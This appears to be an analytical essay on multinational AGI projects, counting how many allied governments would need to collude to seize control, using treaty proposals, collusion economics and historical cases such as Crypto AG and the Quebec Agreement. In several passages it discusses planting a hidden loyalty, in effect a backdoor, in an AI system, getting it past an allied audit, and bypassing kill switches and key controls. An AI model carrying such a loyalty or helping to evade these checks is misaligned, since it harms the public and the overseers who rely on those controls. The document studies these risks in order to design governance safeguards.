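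On some of these decisions, such as budgets, contracts and launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5% if the members had not agreed after 60 days. Canada, Australia and Japan together held exactly that share. If those three always sided with the United States, the Europeans could delay such a decision for 60 days but not stop it. In that case, the number of independent parties required fell from two, the American group and the European one, to one.

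Even where the 12.5% rule stayed in place, the second party existed only as long as the Europeans stayed united. Britain was one of them and also the closest intelligence partner of the United States. Losing four percentage points from Britain would have been enough to eliminate the second party.

The old formula has an advantage over a simple two-thirds rule. It required votes on top of those of the United States, so the United States could never make an important decision alone, no matter how many shares were unsold. A drafter who wanted to repair "Intelsat for AGI" could copy that formula.

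Forethought reports that the members made most decisions unanimously, so it is hard to know how well the formula protected the smaller ones. Everyone may have been satisfied, or the smaller members may have given in before the vote.

American control weakened over time. The permanent agreement, in force from 1973, capped the American share of the votes at 40%. COMSAT, the private American company that had managed the system, lost that job after a transition period ending in 1979. MacAskill's draft treaty likewise sets up interim arrangements, with permanent ones due within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first.

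This is much less reassuring for AGI than for satellites. The countries that accepted American dominance in 1964 could expect it to fade as their own technology improved. A government that had already seized AGI would have little reason to renegotiate. Forethought itself notes that the United States may be less willing to give up influence later if its lead grows.

It also suggests that a project limited to the Five Eyes would have fewer problems with trust and with sharing military technology. That may be true, but if the Five Eyes count as one party, the project would have no member independent of that bloc.

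### An American-led partnership

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes a partnership between the United States, its allies and leading AI companies. The allies include the United Kingdom, EU countries, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Canada and Australia. Belfield's main model is the F-35 fighter programme, in which allies share the costs and the United States has first access to the most advanced capabilities.

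Belfield considers making decisions by consensus, by one vote per country, or by votes weighted by contribution. He thinks each would risk gridlock or let other countries outvote the United States. He expects the US government to make the decisions and to notify or consult allies, who would have no explicit right to decide anything. The AI clusters would be in the United States, and American national security agencies would run their physical, cyber and personnel security.

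The count is therefore one for every function he assigns. Merging allies makes no difference, because nobody needed their agreement in the first place.

The allies would still have some influence, since they could complain or leave. They supply things the project needs, including chips from Taiwan and chipmaking machines from the Netherlands. Belfield thinks this gives them leverage, although he doubts the East Asian allies could do without American protection against China. Leaving would work much better before a seizure than after it, because a government that already controls the AI and the data centre can probably manage for a while without new chips.

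Belfield argues that a joint project would make a surprise attack less likely, because it would be hard to secretly persuade allies and companies to take part. But his design doesn't require the allies' agreement. The United States only has to keep them from finding out, or from acting on what they know. A better argument is that partners would share information about when a training run starts, how long it lasts, and how much computing power and which data it uses. An ally with that information could raise the alarm, though it would have no veto.

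He also mentions that the project could send copies of the weights to licensed companies or public agencies in each member state, under international monitoring, instead of offering access only through a central service. The United States would then no longer have exclusive access to the AI. Each new holder would act as a counterweight but also create another opportunity for seizure, because its copy could be stolen, possibly by the government of the country that hosts it.

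Elsewhere in the paper, on controlling chip exports, Belfield discusses chips that would begin a frontier training run only after every party had approved it cryptographically. If the partnership adopted them, its members would have a real veto over new training runs, but a plotter could still misuse a model that was already trained.

Belfield's proposal includes no staffing quotas. He notes that many government facilities require employees to be citizens, or even to have been born in the country. If the American clusters had similar rules, Americans would hold most of the critical roles. He wants oversight by Congress and the courts, which might be more independent of the US president than some allied cabinets are. Any independent parties in this design would therefore be mostly American.

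### A partnership without the United States or China

A project could instead leave out the country most likely to lead an allied bloc. Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) propose a partnership of "AI bridge powers" in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, a memo published at Oxford. Bridge powers are countries with substantial AI talent and computing power, but not enough to stay at the frontier on their own. The memo puts the American share of the world's AI computing capacity at about 75%, China's at 15% and the EU's at 5%.

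Abecassis and colleagues worry mostly about dependence on American or Chinese AI, rather than about one of the partners seizing the project. They leave the choice of structure to the founders, whom they do not name, and give no voting rule. They want governments to oversee the project while its appointed leaders have the autonomy to act quickly. If those leaders could release weights or change training without asking the governments, a seizure might require only a few executives, and the number of member states would matter much less.

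There are no nationality rules for staff either. The plan is to attract researchers home with good salaries, enough computing power and a sense of purpose. Of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers, 87 come from or work in countries outside the United States and China, so there are plenty of people to recruit. But hiring staff from many countries doesn't guarantee that the people in critical roles will come from many countries.

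In a hypothetical project, the members are the G7 countries other than the United States (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan and the United Kingdom), and any four of the six can release the weights. If each member decides independently, release requires four independent parties. If Canada and the United Kingdom decide as one, it requires as few as three. If France, Germany and Italy, all EU members, decide as one instead, it requires as few as two.

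All six are also American allies. If the United States asked them to hand over the weights and they all complied, the number of independent parties would be one, and that party would be outside the project. Abecassis and colleagues acknowledge that the partnership would need American chips, at least at first, which would give the United States some leverage. Still, persuading four foreign governments to betray a project they founded to reduce their dependence on the United States looks harder than leading a project from the inside.

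The memo makes one argument relevant to collusion. A single state faces few internal constraints on keeping its AI to itself, but members with different strategic interests would find it harder to agree to withhold the technology from others. They might also find it harder to agree on a seizure, provided their interests differ on who should hold power and not just on trade or regulation.

### The Multinational AGI Consortium

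An older design had far more potential members. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposed a consortium that would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Powerful states such as the United States and China could champion it, and every other country could join. Its single facility would be in a neutral place such as Singapore.

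Including China would mean the members weren't all allies, but it would add a party to the count only if some decision required China's agreement, however hostile China was to the other members. Hausenloy and colleagues give no voting rule, so their design doesn't show whether any decision would. They also suggest that many countries could take part in banning outside development while only a few take part in the most advanced research. The states with people inside the research facility could then be a much smaller and friendlier group than the states that signed the treaty.

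The staffing plans do mention nationality. The project would select researchers by expertise, conflicts of interest, security checks and "international representation as possible", but it would set no minimum number from any country and reserve no posts. Researchers would work in separate compartments, which makes it harder for one of them to steal everything but might also leave fewer people able to notice someone else's plot.

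A follow-up report, *Taking control* (2023), adds a "kill switch" that national and international regulators could use to halt AI development or withdraw a model. They would practise using it in regular drills. The report does not specify how many regulators must agree to use the switch, a gap it shares with Forethought's plan.

### The counts compared

The table below gives the smallest number of governments that could perform each function under the rules as written. It assumes that any founder can use Forethought's kill switches alone and that nobody can disconnect them. The ranges for major decisions depend on which shares count and who holds them. For example, under the draft treaty the United States might be able to act alone, or it might need all eight other founders.

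| Design | Function | Parties if all decide separately | After merging the Five Eyes | After merging all US allies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought, "Intelsat for AGI" | Decrypt the weights | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| Forethought, "Intelsat for AGI" | Keep the computers running despite the kill switches | 9 | 5 | 1 |
| Forethought, "Intelsat for AGI" | Make a major decision, under the main text | 6 to 9 | 2 to 5 | 1 |
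| Forethought, "Intelsat for AGI" | Make a major decision, under the draft treaty | 1 to 9 | 1 to 5 | 1 |
| Forethought, "Intelsat for AGI" | Make an ordinary decision | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Belfield, American-led partnership | Make any decision, or control security | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Abecassis and colleagues, bridge powers | Any | No rule given | No rule given | No rule given |
| Hausenloy and colleagues, MAGIC | Any | No rule given | No rule given | No rule given |

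## Is collusion between allied governments cheap?

Treating allied governments as one party assumes they could agree on a seizure with almost no difficulty. An alliance makes parts of such an agreement easier, especially talking in secret, but it helps governments much less with dividing power that one of them could later keep for itself.

A government that wants an ally's help with a seizure has to:

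1. find an ally that might agree, without alerting one that would refuse
2. discuss the plan in secret
3. agree on how to divide the gains
4. convince the ally that it will really get its share
5. have some way to enforce the deal, or accept that the ally will want one
6. hide the plot until nobody can stop it

The plot can fail at any of these steps, so being able to talk in perfect secrecy is little help to a government whose promises nobody believes.

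### Side agreements in organisations

Economists have studied a smaller version of this problem, in which employees collude against their employer. In *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1986), Jean Tirole models an owner who hires a supervisor to watch a worker. The supervisor sometimes gets proof that the worker's job is easier than the owner thinks. She can hide the proof but can't forge it. The worker earns more when the owner overestimates how hard the job is, so he is willing to pay her to hide the proof.

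The owner can prevent this by paying the supervisor more for the proof than the worker would pay to bury it. Suppose her silence is worth 100 to the worker. If he can hand over the full amount, the owner has to offer at least 100. But secret payments are often worth less to the recipient than they cost the payer, and later models of this kind allow for that. If the worker has to pay in favours that cost him 100 and are worth only 60 to her, a reward of just over 60 keeps her honest.

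In the invented project from earlier sections, Verran plants a hidden loyalty in the AI, and an official from its ally Marsk runs the audit. Verran is the worker and Marsk is the supervisor. Their alliance lets Verran reward Marsk with much less waste, because Verran already gives Marsk intelligence, weapons and protection, and few people would notice if it gave a little more. Verran can also offer Marsk a share in control of the most powerful technology in the world. The project probably can't make a better offer, so its best hope is that Marsk won't believe Verran's.

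Tirole assumes that the worker and the supervisor keep their bargain, although no court would enforce it. In practice, people often keep such bargains because they want to make more of them. Suppose Verran gets 20 a year from its alliance with Marsk, starting next year, and values each year at 90% of the one before. The alliance's future is then worth 180 to Verran, so it won't betray Marsk for a one-off gain of 100. After a seizure, though, Verran's AI could do most of what Marsk used to do for Verran. If the alliance is then worth only 5 a year, its future is worth 45, so Verran would gain by betraying Marsk for the same 100, and Marsk can work this out in advance.

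Colluders also have to worry about what they don't know about each other. *Collusion Under Asymmetric Information* (Jean-Jacques Laffont and David Martimort, 1997) models two firms that each know their own costs but not the other's. Each is tempted to lie to the other to get a better deal, so the side agreement has to give both a reason to tell the truth. Marsk might similarly exaggerate its scruples to get a larger share. Allies who have worked together for decades can probably judge each other's scruples fairly well, but Marsk has never seen how Verran behaves when it doesn't need anyone's help.

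Laffont and Martimort argue in *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior* (1999) that splitting a regulator's job between two regulators can make collusion more expensive, because each then knows only part of what the firm wants to hide. A joint project could split its audit for the same reason. This wouldn't help much if Tole and Marsk each ran one half and both followed Verran.

### What the UKUSA agreement makes cheaper

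The Five Eyes arrangement grew out of the UKUSA agreement, which the British and American boards for signals intelligence (the interception of communications) signed on 5 March 1946. Each side agreed to share the foreign messages it intercepted, its translations and its codebreaking methods, with as few exceptions as possible. Each posted liaison officers to the other country, who generally had free access to the offices that produced the intelligence. Both promised not to work with third parties on these matters without the other's consent, and not to tell any third party that the agreement existed. The two governments did not publish the text until 2010.

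Existing ties between allied governments would make collusion much easier. Officials already know whom to approach, have secure lines and can meet without attracting attention. Sounding out an ally is also less risky, because an official can present a question about seizing the model weights as contingency planning and drop it if the reaction is bad. Their intelligence services have decades of practice at keeping secrets from other friendly governments.

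The armed forces made similar promises. In a security agreement published by the US State Department, the American chiefs of staff promised to make every effort to protect British military information, not to disclose it to a third nation without British consent, and not to use it for non-military production. Although the two countries were close allies, they evidently wanted a written commitment that one would not profit from the other's secrets.

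The UKUSA agreement mostly covers things that both partners can have in full. If Britain gives the United States a decoded message, Britain still has it. Final authority over a superintelligence is different, because two governments that disagree about what it should do can't both have their way.

The agreement also has no court or penalties, and either side can end it at any time by giving notice. This has worked for intelligence because each side wants to keep receiving intercepts, but the agreement offers little protection against a partner that no longer needs them.

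### Crypto AG

The Swiss company Crypto AG sold cipher equipment to more than 120 countries between the 1950s and the 2000s. In 1970 the CIA and the BND, West Germany's foreign intelligence service, secretly bought the company in equal shares for about $5.75 million. They had it sell machines whose codes they could break. Greg Miller reconstructed the operation from both services' internal histories in the Washington Post's *The intelligence coup of the century* (2020).

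The two services easily divided the gains. Both could read the messages, and they split the company's profits every year. According to the German history, the BND delivered the CIA's share in cash in an underground car park.

The Americans wanted to spy on all but their closest allies, and the Germans were uneasy about targeting NATO members such as Italy and Turkey. In 1992 Iran arrested one of the company's salesmen, Hans Bühler, who knew nothing about the operation, and held him for nine months. The BND feared exposure and sold its share to the CIA in 1993 for $17 million. The CIA kept the company until 2018.

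Two allied services ran a joint deception for 23 years at very little cost. The Baltimore Sun reported in 1995 that American intelligence had rigged the machines, but the full story of the ownership came out only in 2020, half a century after the purchase. At least four other governments, including the British and the Swedish, knew about the operation or received intelligence from it, and none of them warned the customers. This is a worrying precedent for any project that expects friendly governments to raise the alarm, although keeping quiet about espionage is much less serious than keeping quiet about a seizure of the project.

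The secrecy of the Crypto AG operation would be harder to repeat in some ways. Crypto AG's customers were in distant capitals with a sealed machine, while the other members of a joint project would have staff in the building. A seizure also has to become visible eventually, whereas listening to messages leaves few traces. But the plotters might need to keep their secret for only a few weeks. The historical record is also biased because it omits undiscovered collusion.

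### The 2003 request to GCHQ

On 31 January 2003, Frank Koza, an official at the US National Security Agency (NSA), emailed its British counterpart, GCHQ, to ask for help spying on members of the United Nations Security Council. The United States and Britain wanted the Council to back a war against Iraq, and several members had not decided how to vote. Koza named Angola, Bulgaria, Cameroon, Chile, Guinea and Pakistan as targets.

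Katharine Gun, a translator at GCHQ, leaked the email. Bright, Vulliamy and Beaumont published it in the Observer on 2 March 2003, in *Revealed: US dirty tricks to win vote on Iraq war*. Prosecutors charged Gun under the Official Secrets Act but dropped the case in February 2004.

Asking for Britain's help took the NSA almost no effort. The two agencies exchanged requests all the time, so Koza didn't have to find a partner, build trust or offer anything in return. How far GCHQ complied has never become public, so the episode is better evidence that asking an ally is easy than that the ally will automatically agree.

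An ordinary email between the agencies was convenient, but it reached Gun, who objected. The owners of Crypto AG shared their secret with a much smaller group. A careful plotter would do the same, but would then lose some of the benefit of having two large agencies that routinely work together. What governments would agree to does not show how often their staff would act as Gun did.

The email reached the public after 30 days, and the invasion began 18 days later. A similar leak might stop a plot that needs several months to train a hidden loyalty into an AI, but it would come far too late if the plotters could copy the weights in an afternoon.

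### An ally who consented and was then discarded

Britain and the United States have already shared a project to build a decisive weapon. On 19 August 1943, Churchill and Roosevelt signed a secret agreement in Quebec to pool their work on the atomic bomb. Under the terms in Atomic Archive's *Quebec Agreement* (1943), neither country would use the bomb against the other. Each also needed the other's consent to use it against anyone else or to give third parties information about it. A committee of three Americans, two Britons and a Canadian would oversee the work.

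Formally, Britain had a veto over the use of the atomic bomb. On 4 July 1945 its representative, Field Marshal Henry Maitland Wilson, agreed to the bomb's use against Japan, and the Combined Policy Committee recorded the decision. Requiring Britain's consent added hardly any protection.

Britain consented readily because it wanted much the same outcome. It was also at war with Japan and had helped to build the bomb. Its consent therefore doesn't prove that it would have agreed to whatever the United States proposed. Better evidence of deference comes from 1944, when the United States discovered that Britain had secretly promised to share nuclear information with France after the war. The Americans and Canadians objected, and Britain broke its promise, siding with its stronger partner even though it had a reason not to.

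Britain had much less success getting its share afterwards. In September 1944, Roosevelt and Churchill agreed that full collaboration should continue after Japan's defeat unless both countries decided to end it. Roosevelt died the following April. When the British mentioned the agreement that June, the Americans couldn't find their copy, which somebody had apparently misfiled among Roosevelt's papers.

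In November 1945, President Truman and the new British prime minister, Clement Attlee, agreed to replace mutual consent with "prior consultation". The next spring, Truman told Attlee that he did not consider the United States obliged to help Britain build an atomic energy plant. Congress then passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which stopped the government from sharing nuclear secrets even with allies. British scientists still in the United States lost access to papers they had written days before.

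Nobody had planned from the start to cheat Britain, but the deal still collapsed. One leader died, a document went missing, and the legislature that changed the law did not know about the promise. Secrecy had made the deal easier to reach, but it left Britain unable to appeal to Congress or the public when the Americans stopped honouring it. Parties to a seizure would have a worse version of this problem, because their deal would be a crime.

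The Quebec Agreement also shows that a junior partner may accept a bad division of the gains. Britain gave up any claim to the industrial and commercial benefits of atomic energy beyond what the American president considered fair. Churchill thought this was the best deal available and that Britain had to accept it to get the technical information it needed. An ally that fears being shut out of AGI altogether might likewise settle for a promise it doesn't fully trust.

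The secret also leaked quickly. A Soviet agent reported details of the agreement to Moscow 16 days after the signing, while Congress learned of it only in 1947 and the British parliament in 1954. An allied bloc could hide such an agreement from its own citizens for years while a hostile intelligence service knew its details. Whether that makes a seizure harder depends on what the hostile government does with the information.

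Britain decided in January 1947 to build its own atomic bomb. After it succeeded, the United States changed the law in 1958 and resumed nuclear cooperation. So an ally that loses its share can win it back if it has its own scientists and about ten years. A government shut out of a superintelligence might not have that long, and it would be competing with the AI as well as the people who controlled it.

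### Do democratic coalitions resist a takeover?

MacAskill is more optimistic about allies. In his plan for Forethought, he gives two reasons why a coalition of democracies is less likely to become authoritarian than a single democracy. First, each member fears that the others will take its power away, so members will probably insist on checks and balances. Second, few democratic leaders want to be autocrats, so the median leader of a coalition is much less likely to want that power than a leader picked at random.

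His first reason explains why allies ask for protection, but not whether they get protection that lasts. Britain had a written veto in 1943 and lost it because the weapons, the factories and most of the money were American. A member of a joint project would be better protected by something its partners can't cancel, such as computers on its own territory or a part of the key that the other members need.

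A government can also join a plot because it fears being left out. In the invented project, Verran's bloc still needs a fifth key from Ister, Quill or Osmar. Suppose an honest project is worth 10 to Ister, joining the seizure is worth 6 because Verran might discard Ister later, and being left out is worth nothing. If Ister refuses, Quill or Osmar accepts with probability *q*. Refusing is then worth 10 × (1 − *q*) on average, so Ister does better by joining if *q* is above 40%. All three governments could therefore prefer the honest project and still compete to join the seizure.

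If a release took all seven keys, Ister could stop the seizure by refusing, whatever Quill and Osmar did. Refusing would be worth 10 to Ister, and joining at most 6. A higher threshold therefore increases the number of parties who must agree and also gives frightened members a reason to hold out. This only works if Verran cannot bypass the keys.

The second reason is strong if leaders decide independently. Suppose each of the nine founders in Forethought's plan has a 10% chance of having a leader who wants autocracy. The chance that at least five of the nine do is then about 1 in 1,100, compared with 1 in 10 if a single country is in charge.

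But that protection depends on the median leader making the decisions. In Forethought's plan the United States can decide most matters alone, so the risk on those matters is still 1 in 10. A larger coalition is also more likely to contain at least one would-be autocrat, and with nine leaders the chance is about 61%. Such a leader is fairly harmless if he needs four willing colleagues, but he is dangerous if he controls the data centre or the audit. Leaders also aren't entirely independent, because the same economic crisis or war scare can bring similar people to power in several countries at once.

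More importantly, leaders don't have to want autocracy to take part in a bloc capture. A prime minister who would never cancel an election might still help her allies gain permanent dominance over China, particularly if she thought China was about to do the same to them. The governments behind Crypto AG spied on more than a hundred countries without giving up democracy at home. MacAskill's second reason is therefore much better evidence against a dictatorship over the coalition's own citizens than against a joint seizure of power against everyone else.

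### Allied disputes over AI and intelligence in 2025 and 2026

Recent disputes suggest that the Five Eyes governments are not a single actor, although none of these disputes comes close to testing their loyalty in a seizure of the project.

In June 2026 the US government ordered the American company Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The government cited national security, and Anthropic believed officials were concerned about a way to bypass one of the safeguards, according to LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access*. The order also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, according to Mondaq's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access To Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. Anthropic responded by switching off both models for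 all customers.

The order covered all foreign nationals, so it treated British and Canadian engineers the same as Chinese ones. A joint project hosted in the United States could face the same problem. If American officials can use export controls to cut off every foreigner's access to a model overnight, the allies' staff are a weak check unless the founding treaty forbids this and someone can enforce the ban.

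A dispute with Britain followed in September. The White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for dangerous capabilities, until US authorities had reviewed them. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* attributes the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior American official said the government wanted to secure US systems before sharing the models with partners.

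The request had no legal force, and its effect was limited. The institute had already tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release. It did not get Anthropic's Mythos 5.1, which was available only to a set of American organisations.

British officials played down the damage in public, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*, but lobbied in private. The Trump administration had reversed its request by 11 October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), which cites the Telegraph. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, confirmed that the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He credited a recent summit with King Charles for the breakthrough, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

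The episode is evidence against equal sharing, because the United States put itself ahead of even its closest intelligence partner. It is weaker evidence that Britain would resist a seizure, because Britain depended on American models, avoided a public fight and got its access back in less than three weeks. Narayan told reporters that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to The Indian Express. A minister who says this publicly would presumably be at least as sceptical of a secret promise to share control of AGI.

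The allies have also taken different sides in public. The leaders of Australia and Canada signed the Finnish president's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which asks for mandatory testing before release and suggests exploring a new international institution. The list of signatories published on 21 September did not include the United States, Britain or New Zealand. President Trump had dismissed worldwide AI regulation as a "globalist scheme", so Canada and Australia were backing a proposal close to what he had rejected.

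Australia, Canada, Germany and the Netherlands, four of the nine founders in Forethought's plan, signed the call. Under that plan, four refusals are exactly enough to stop the others from decrypting the weights. But it would be a mistake to rely on this, because the call is not binding, as the Hindustan Times pointed out, and signing it required very little. Not signing doesn't prove loyalty to Washington either. Stanciuc (2026) noted in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* that the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, wanted to broker a global agreement himself.

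The groupings also change from one declaration to the next. Canada was the only Five Eyes government listed as a signatory on 9 November in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026). France signed this time, although it had been missing in September, and Australia did not. Both declarations remained open to new signatures.

Intelligence sharing is a more serious test. In November 2025, CNN reported that Britain had stopped giving the United States intelligence about boats suspected of carrying drugs in the Caribbean, because British officials thought American strikes on such boats were illegal and did not want to be complicit. Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, disputed the report. If the report is accurate, Britain refused to help its most important ally with a particular operation, even though the two countries' intelligence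 services are as close as any in the world.

According to CNN, the suspension had lasted more than a month before it became public. Britain withdrew its help but did not denounce the strikes or try to prevent them. This kind of refusal would be very useful in a project where a seizure needs Britain's key, because Britain could decline to use it, but nearly useless in a project that relied on Britain to warn others.

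The United States has also used intelligence sharing to apply pressure. In March 2025 it stopped sharing intelligence with Ukraine for about a week, during a dispute over peace negotiations. Ukraine is not a treaty ally, but treaty allies also depend on American intelligence, and they could see what they might lose by refusing US demands.

### When an alliance lowers the cost

Allies can collude easily when they want the same result, can all benefit from it and have to do little beyond their normal work. The Crypto AG operation met all three conditions. A seizure of the project best meets them when allies only have to stay silent, for example if an allied auditor notices a hidden loyalty and his government tells him to leave it out of the report. In such cases, it is reasonable to count close allies as one party until evidence suggests otherwise.

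An ally that has to turn a key may be giving up its only leverage over its partner. A sensible government would want a safeguard first, such as its own copy of the weights and enough computers to run it. That makes the plot larger, slower and easier to notice, though it might still go ahead. Counting the two allies as one party therefore probably understates the difficulty, and the true number of independent parties is somewhere between the count that merges allies and the count that treats every government separately.

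This creates a trade-off for the project's designers. Spreading computers and weights among the members makes each of them harder to discard, which helps them resist a seizure. It also makes joining a seizure safer for them, because a plotter can't easily cheat an ally that has its own copy of the AI. The extra protection is most useful when the members that receive it don't share a patron.

AI could eventually solve the plotters' main problem, which is trusting each other. They could train a system to obey them jointly and enforce the division they had agreed on. But each partner would have to make sure that nobody had given the system a hidden loyalty to one government. If the methods for checking this are poor, the junior partners are as exposed to a hidden loyalty as the honest members of the project. Better methods would help the honest members catch a plot, but they would also make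 it easier for plotters to trust each other.

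## Do staff act for the governments of their own countries?

Governments need people inside the project to carry out most kinds of seizure. In the invented project, a Marsk official runs the audit. She is part of Verran's bloc only if Marsk follows Verran and she follows Marsk. She might instead report the plot, or quietly fail to do what Marsk asks.

Researchers have measured how often international officials favour their own countries, and some have also checked whether officials favour their countries' allies. Both matter here because capture by a bloc may require an official to help a government other than her own.

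### How governments influence their nationals

Secondment gives a government the most direct influence over staff. The government lends an official to the project but remains her employer, usually pays her, and can recall her. She expects to return to her ministry, where people may decide on her next promotion after she has disappointed them.

A permanent official of the project doesn't depend on her government for her salary, but she may want a job at home one day. That can influence her even if her government gives her no instructions, because she can often guess what it would like.

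Governments can also put pressure on staff through their families and property. In September 2018 Meng Hongwei, the Chinese president of Interpol, the international police organisation, flew home and disappeared. China later announced that it had detained him, and a court sentenced him to more than 13 years in prison for bribery. Whether or not the charges were true, his position at Interpol didn't protect him. Democracies rarely go so far, but they can withdraw a security clearance, which ends most careers in secret work.

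National secrecy laws mostly restrict what people can disclose. Britain's Official Secrets Act of 1989 binds intelligence staff for life and gives them no public-interest defence. A British engineer who used to work in intelligence might recognise a plot from something she learned there, and commit a crime by explaining to the project how she recognised it. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 also requires citizens to assist with intelligence work.

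Finally, an official may help her government because she thinks it is right, particularly if she fears a hostile country. A project can't remove this motive by changing her contract. But conviction can also turn people against their governments, as it did when Katharine Gun leaked the request that GCHQ had received from the United States. Arkady Shevchenko, a Soviet citizen with one of the highest posts in the UN secretariat, secretly worked for the CIA for more than two years before he defected in 1978.

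Most of these methods work only on a government's own nationals. Verran can't recall a Marsk official or cut her pension, so it has to ask Marsk's government to do so. But Verran could bribe or persuade her directly.

### The duty of independence

Article 100 of the UN Charter forbids UN staff to "seek or receive instructions from any government". It also binds member states not to try to influence the staff.

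Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, thought it was unrealistic to expect international staff to be neutral. In 1961 he told the journalist Walter Lippmann that there were neutral countries but no neutral men. He wanted to replace the UN secretary-general with three people, representing the Western, socialist and non-aligned states. Dag Hammarskjöld, the secretary-general, replied in a lecture at Oxford that international officials could have political opinions as long as they followed the Charter in their work. Khrushchev accepted that staff were partisan and tried to balance them, while Hammarskjöld relied on their integrity.

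The United States, like the Soviet Union, put pressure on UN staff. In January 1953, during a hunt for communists at home, President Truman ordered loyalty investigations of US citizens who worked for the UN. Hammarskjöld's predecessor, Trygve Lie, let the FBI work inside the headquarters.

Article 100 is also hard to enforce. The secretary-general can dismiss an official who takes instructions from a government, but has little power over the government itself. A similar rule in a joint AI project would at least make clear that such instructions are illegitimate, which might encourage some officials to refuse them.

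### EU commissioners and farm money

Members of the European Commission, who each run a policy area such as trade or agriculture, also promise not to take instructions from governments, though their home governments nominate them. In *Towards the Greater Good?*, Kai Gehring and Stephan Schneider (2018) tested whether the commissioners' nationality still influences who gets the EU's money.

They focused on the commissioner for agriculture, who alone was responsible for the largest fund in the EU budget. They estimated that when one of a country's nationals held the post, the country's share of the whole budget rose by about one percentage point, worth €850 million a year.

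A country might get the post of agriculture commissioner just as its share is about to rise for some other reason. Gehring and Schneider found no sign that trends differed beforehand, and they argue that unmeasured differences would have to be implausibly large to explain the result. Still, the EU has only one agriculture commissioner at a time, so the estimate depends on few people.

The result also doesn't show why the commissioners favoured their countries. They may have taken instructions from their governments, hoped for a career in national politics, or understood their own countries' farmers best. Only the first two reasons would be much help to a government planning to seize the project.

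Budget shares add up to 100%, so the extra point came at the expense of the other members, many of them military allies of the country that gained. A commissioner could still favour some allies over others, but the effect that Gehring and Schneider measured is loyalty to one's own country over its allies.

### Judges at the International Court of Justice

The International Court of Justice settles disputes between states, and its judgments show how each judge voted. It has 15 permanent judges. If none of them comes from a country involved in a case, that country can appoint an extra judge, called an ad hoc judge, for that case only.

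Posner and de Figueiredo (2005), in *Is the International Court of Justice Biased?*, found that in cases from 1946 to 2004, judges voted for their home country, or the country that had appointed them, about 90% of the time. Ma and Guo (2017), in *An Empirical Study of the Voting Pattern of Judges*, repeated the study with 270 votes in 18 cases from 2005 to 2016. Of the 35 judges with a tie to one side, 31 voted for that side. The other judges split almost evenly.

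Nearly 90% of judges with a tie to a country supported it, but about half would have done so anyway. The tie raised a judge's chance of supporting the country by about 40 percentage points.

Nationality doesn't explain all of the effect either. Of the 35 judges, 33 were ad hoc, and an ad hoc judge can be a foreigner. Ukraine and Burkina Faso, for example, both appointed Frenchmen. A country also chooses its ad hoc judge after it knows what the dispute is about, so it can look for someone who agrees with its case.

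Ma and Guo cite an older study by Il Ro Suh, covering 1922 to 1967, which found that about 91% of ad hoc judges supported the government that had appointed them, while only about 70% of permanent judges supported their home country. In a joint project, officials whom a government picks for particular posts resemble ad hoc judges, while those whom the project hires for long careers resemble permanent judges. Suh's figures suggest that officials picked by a government are a good deal more likely to side with it than career staff are to side with their home countries.

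Only four of the judges in Ma and Guo's sample voted against the country that had appointed them, and in all four cases the court was unanimous. No judge with a tie to a country voted against that country when even one colleague supported it. These four judges may have put the law first because it was clear, which would be reassuring, since a seizure clearly breaks the rules. But they may also have felt free to vote against their side because their votes couldn't change the result. By contrast, a head of audit who discovers a hidden loyalty might stop the plot by reporting it.

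The evidence of favouritism towards allies is much weaker. Posner and de Figueiredo found little or no sign that military alignments influenced judges. They did find that judges favoured countries about as rich as their own and, less clearly, countries with a similar political system or culture. Because most NATO members are rich democracies, such a preference could look like loyalty to the alliance.

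Ma and Guo found no such effect for wealth, and the effect of political systems disappeared when they accounted for judges' ties to the parties. A shared language may have mattered, which would be relevant to the mostly English-speaking Five Eyes, but the numbers are too small to support a firm conclusion. Of the 14 judges from countries that spoke the respondent's language, 11 voted for the respondent, compared with 47% of other judges. Only 7 of 16 judges supported an applicant that shared their language, though six of the nine who didn't were in cases where both sides spoke it.

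A single case can also be misleading. When Australia won a case against Japan about whaling in 2014, the British, American and New Zealand judges all voted for Australia, but so did the Chinese and Russian judges. The first three votes alone therefore don't show Five Eyes loyalty.

Courts have some protection against biased judges. The founders of the court's predecessor expected national judges to look after their countries' interests, so they arranged for each side to have one. If both are biased, their votes cancel out. Large panels also help. Scholars cited in Dothan's *The Motivations of Individual Judges and How They Act as a Group* have argued that judges on such panels rarely get the chance to tip a case in their home country's favour. A project's head of security doesn't sit on a panel, so if she is biased, no colleague can outvote her.

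### Judges at the European Court of Human Rights

The European Court of Human Rights mostly hears complaints by individuals against governments. In *The Impartiality of International Judges*, Erik Voeten (2008) analysed the judges' dissents to compare how willing they were to rule against different governments. He found no evidence that judges systematically favoured countries because of geopolitics or shared culture.

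There was some evidence that judges favoured their own governments when their careers were insecure. At the time, they served renewable six-year terms, and a judge who wanted another term needed her government's support. Since 2010 they have served a single nine-year term, so they no longer need that support to be reappointed, but they still need to find a job afterwards.

Voeten also found that judges from former socialist countries were more likely to rule against their own governments and other former socialist governments. He suggests they wanted to correct a particular set of injustices.

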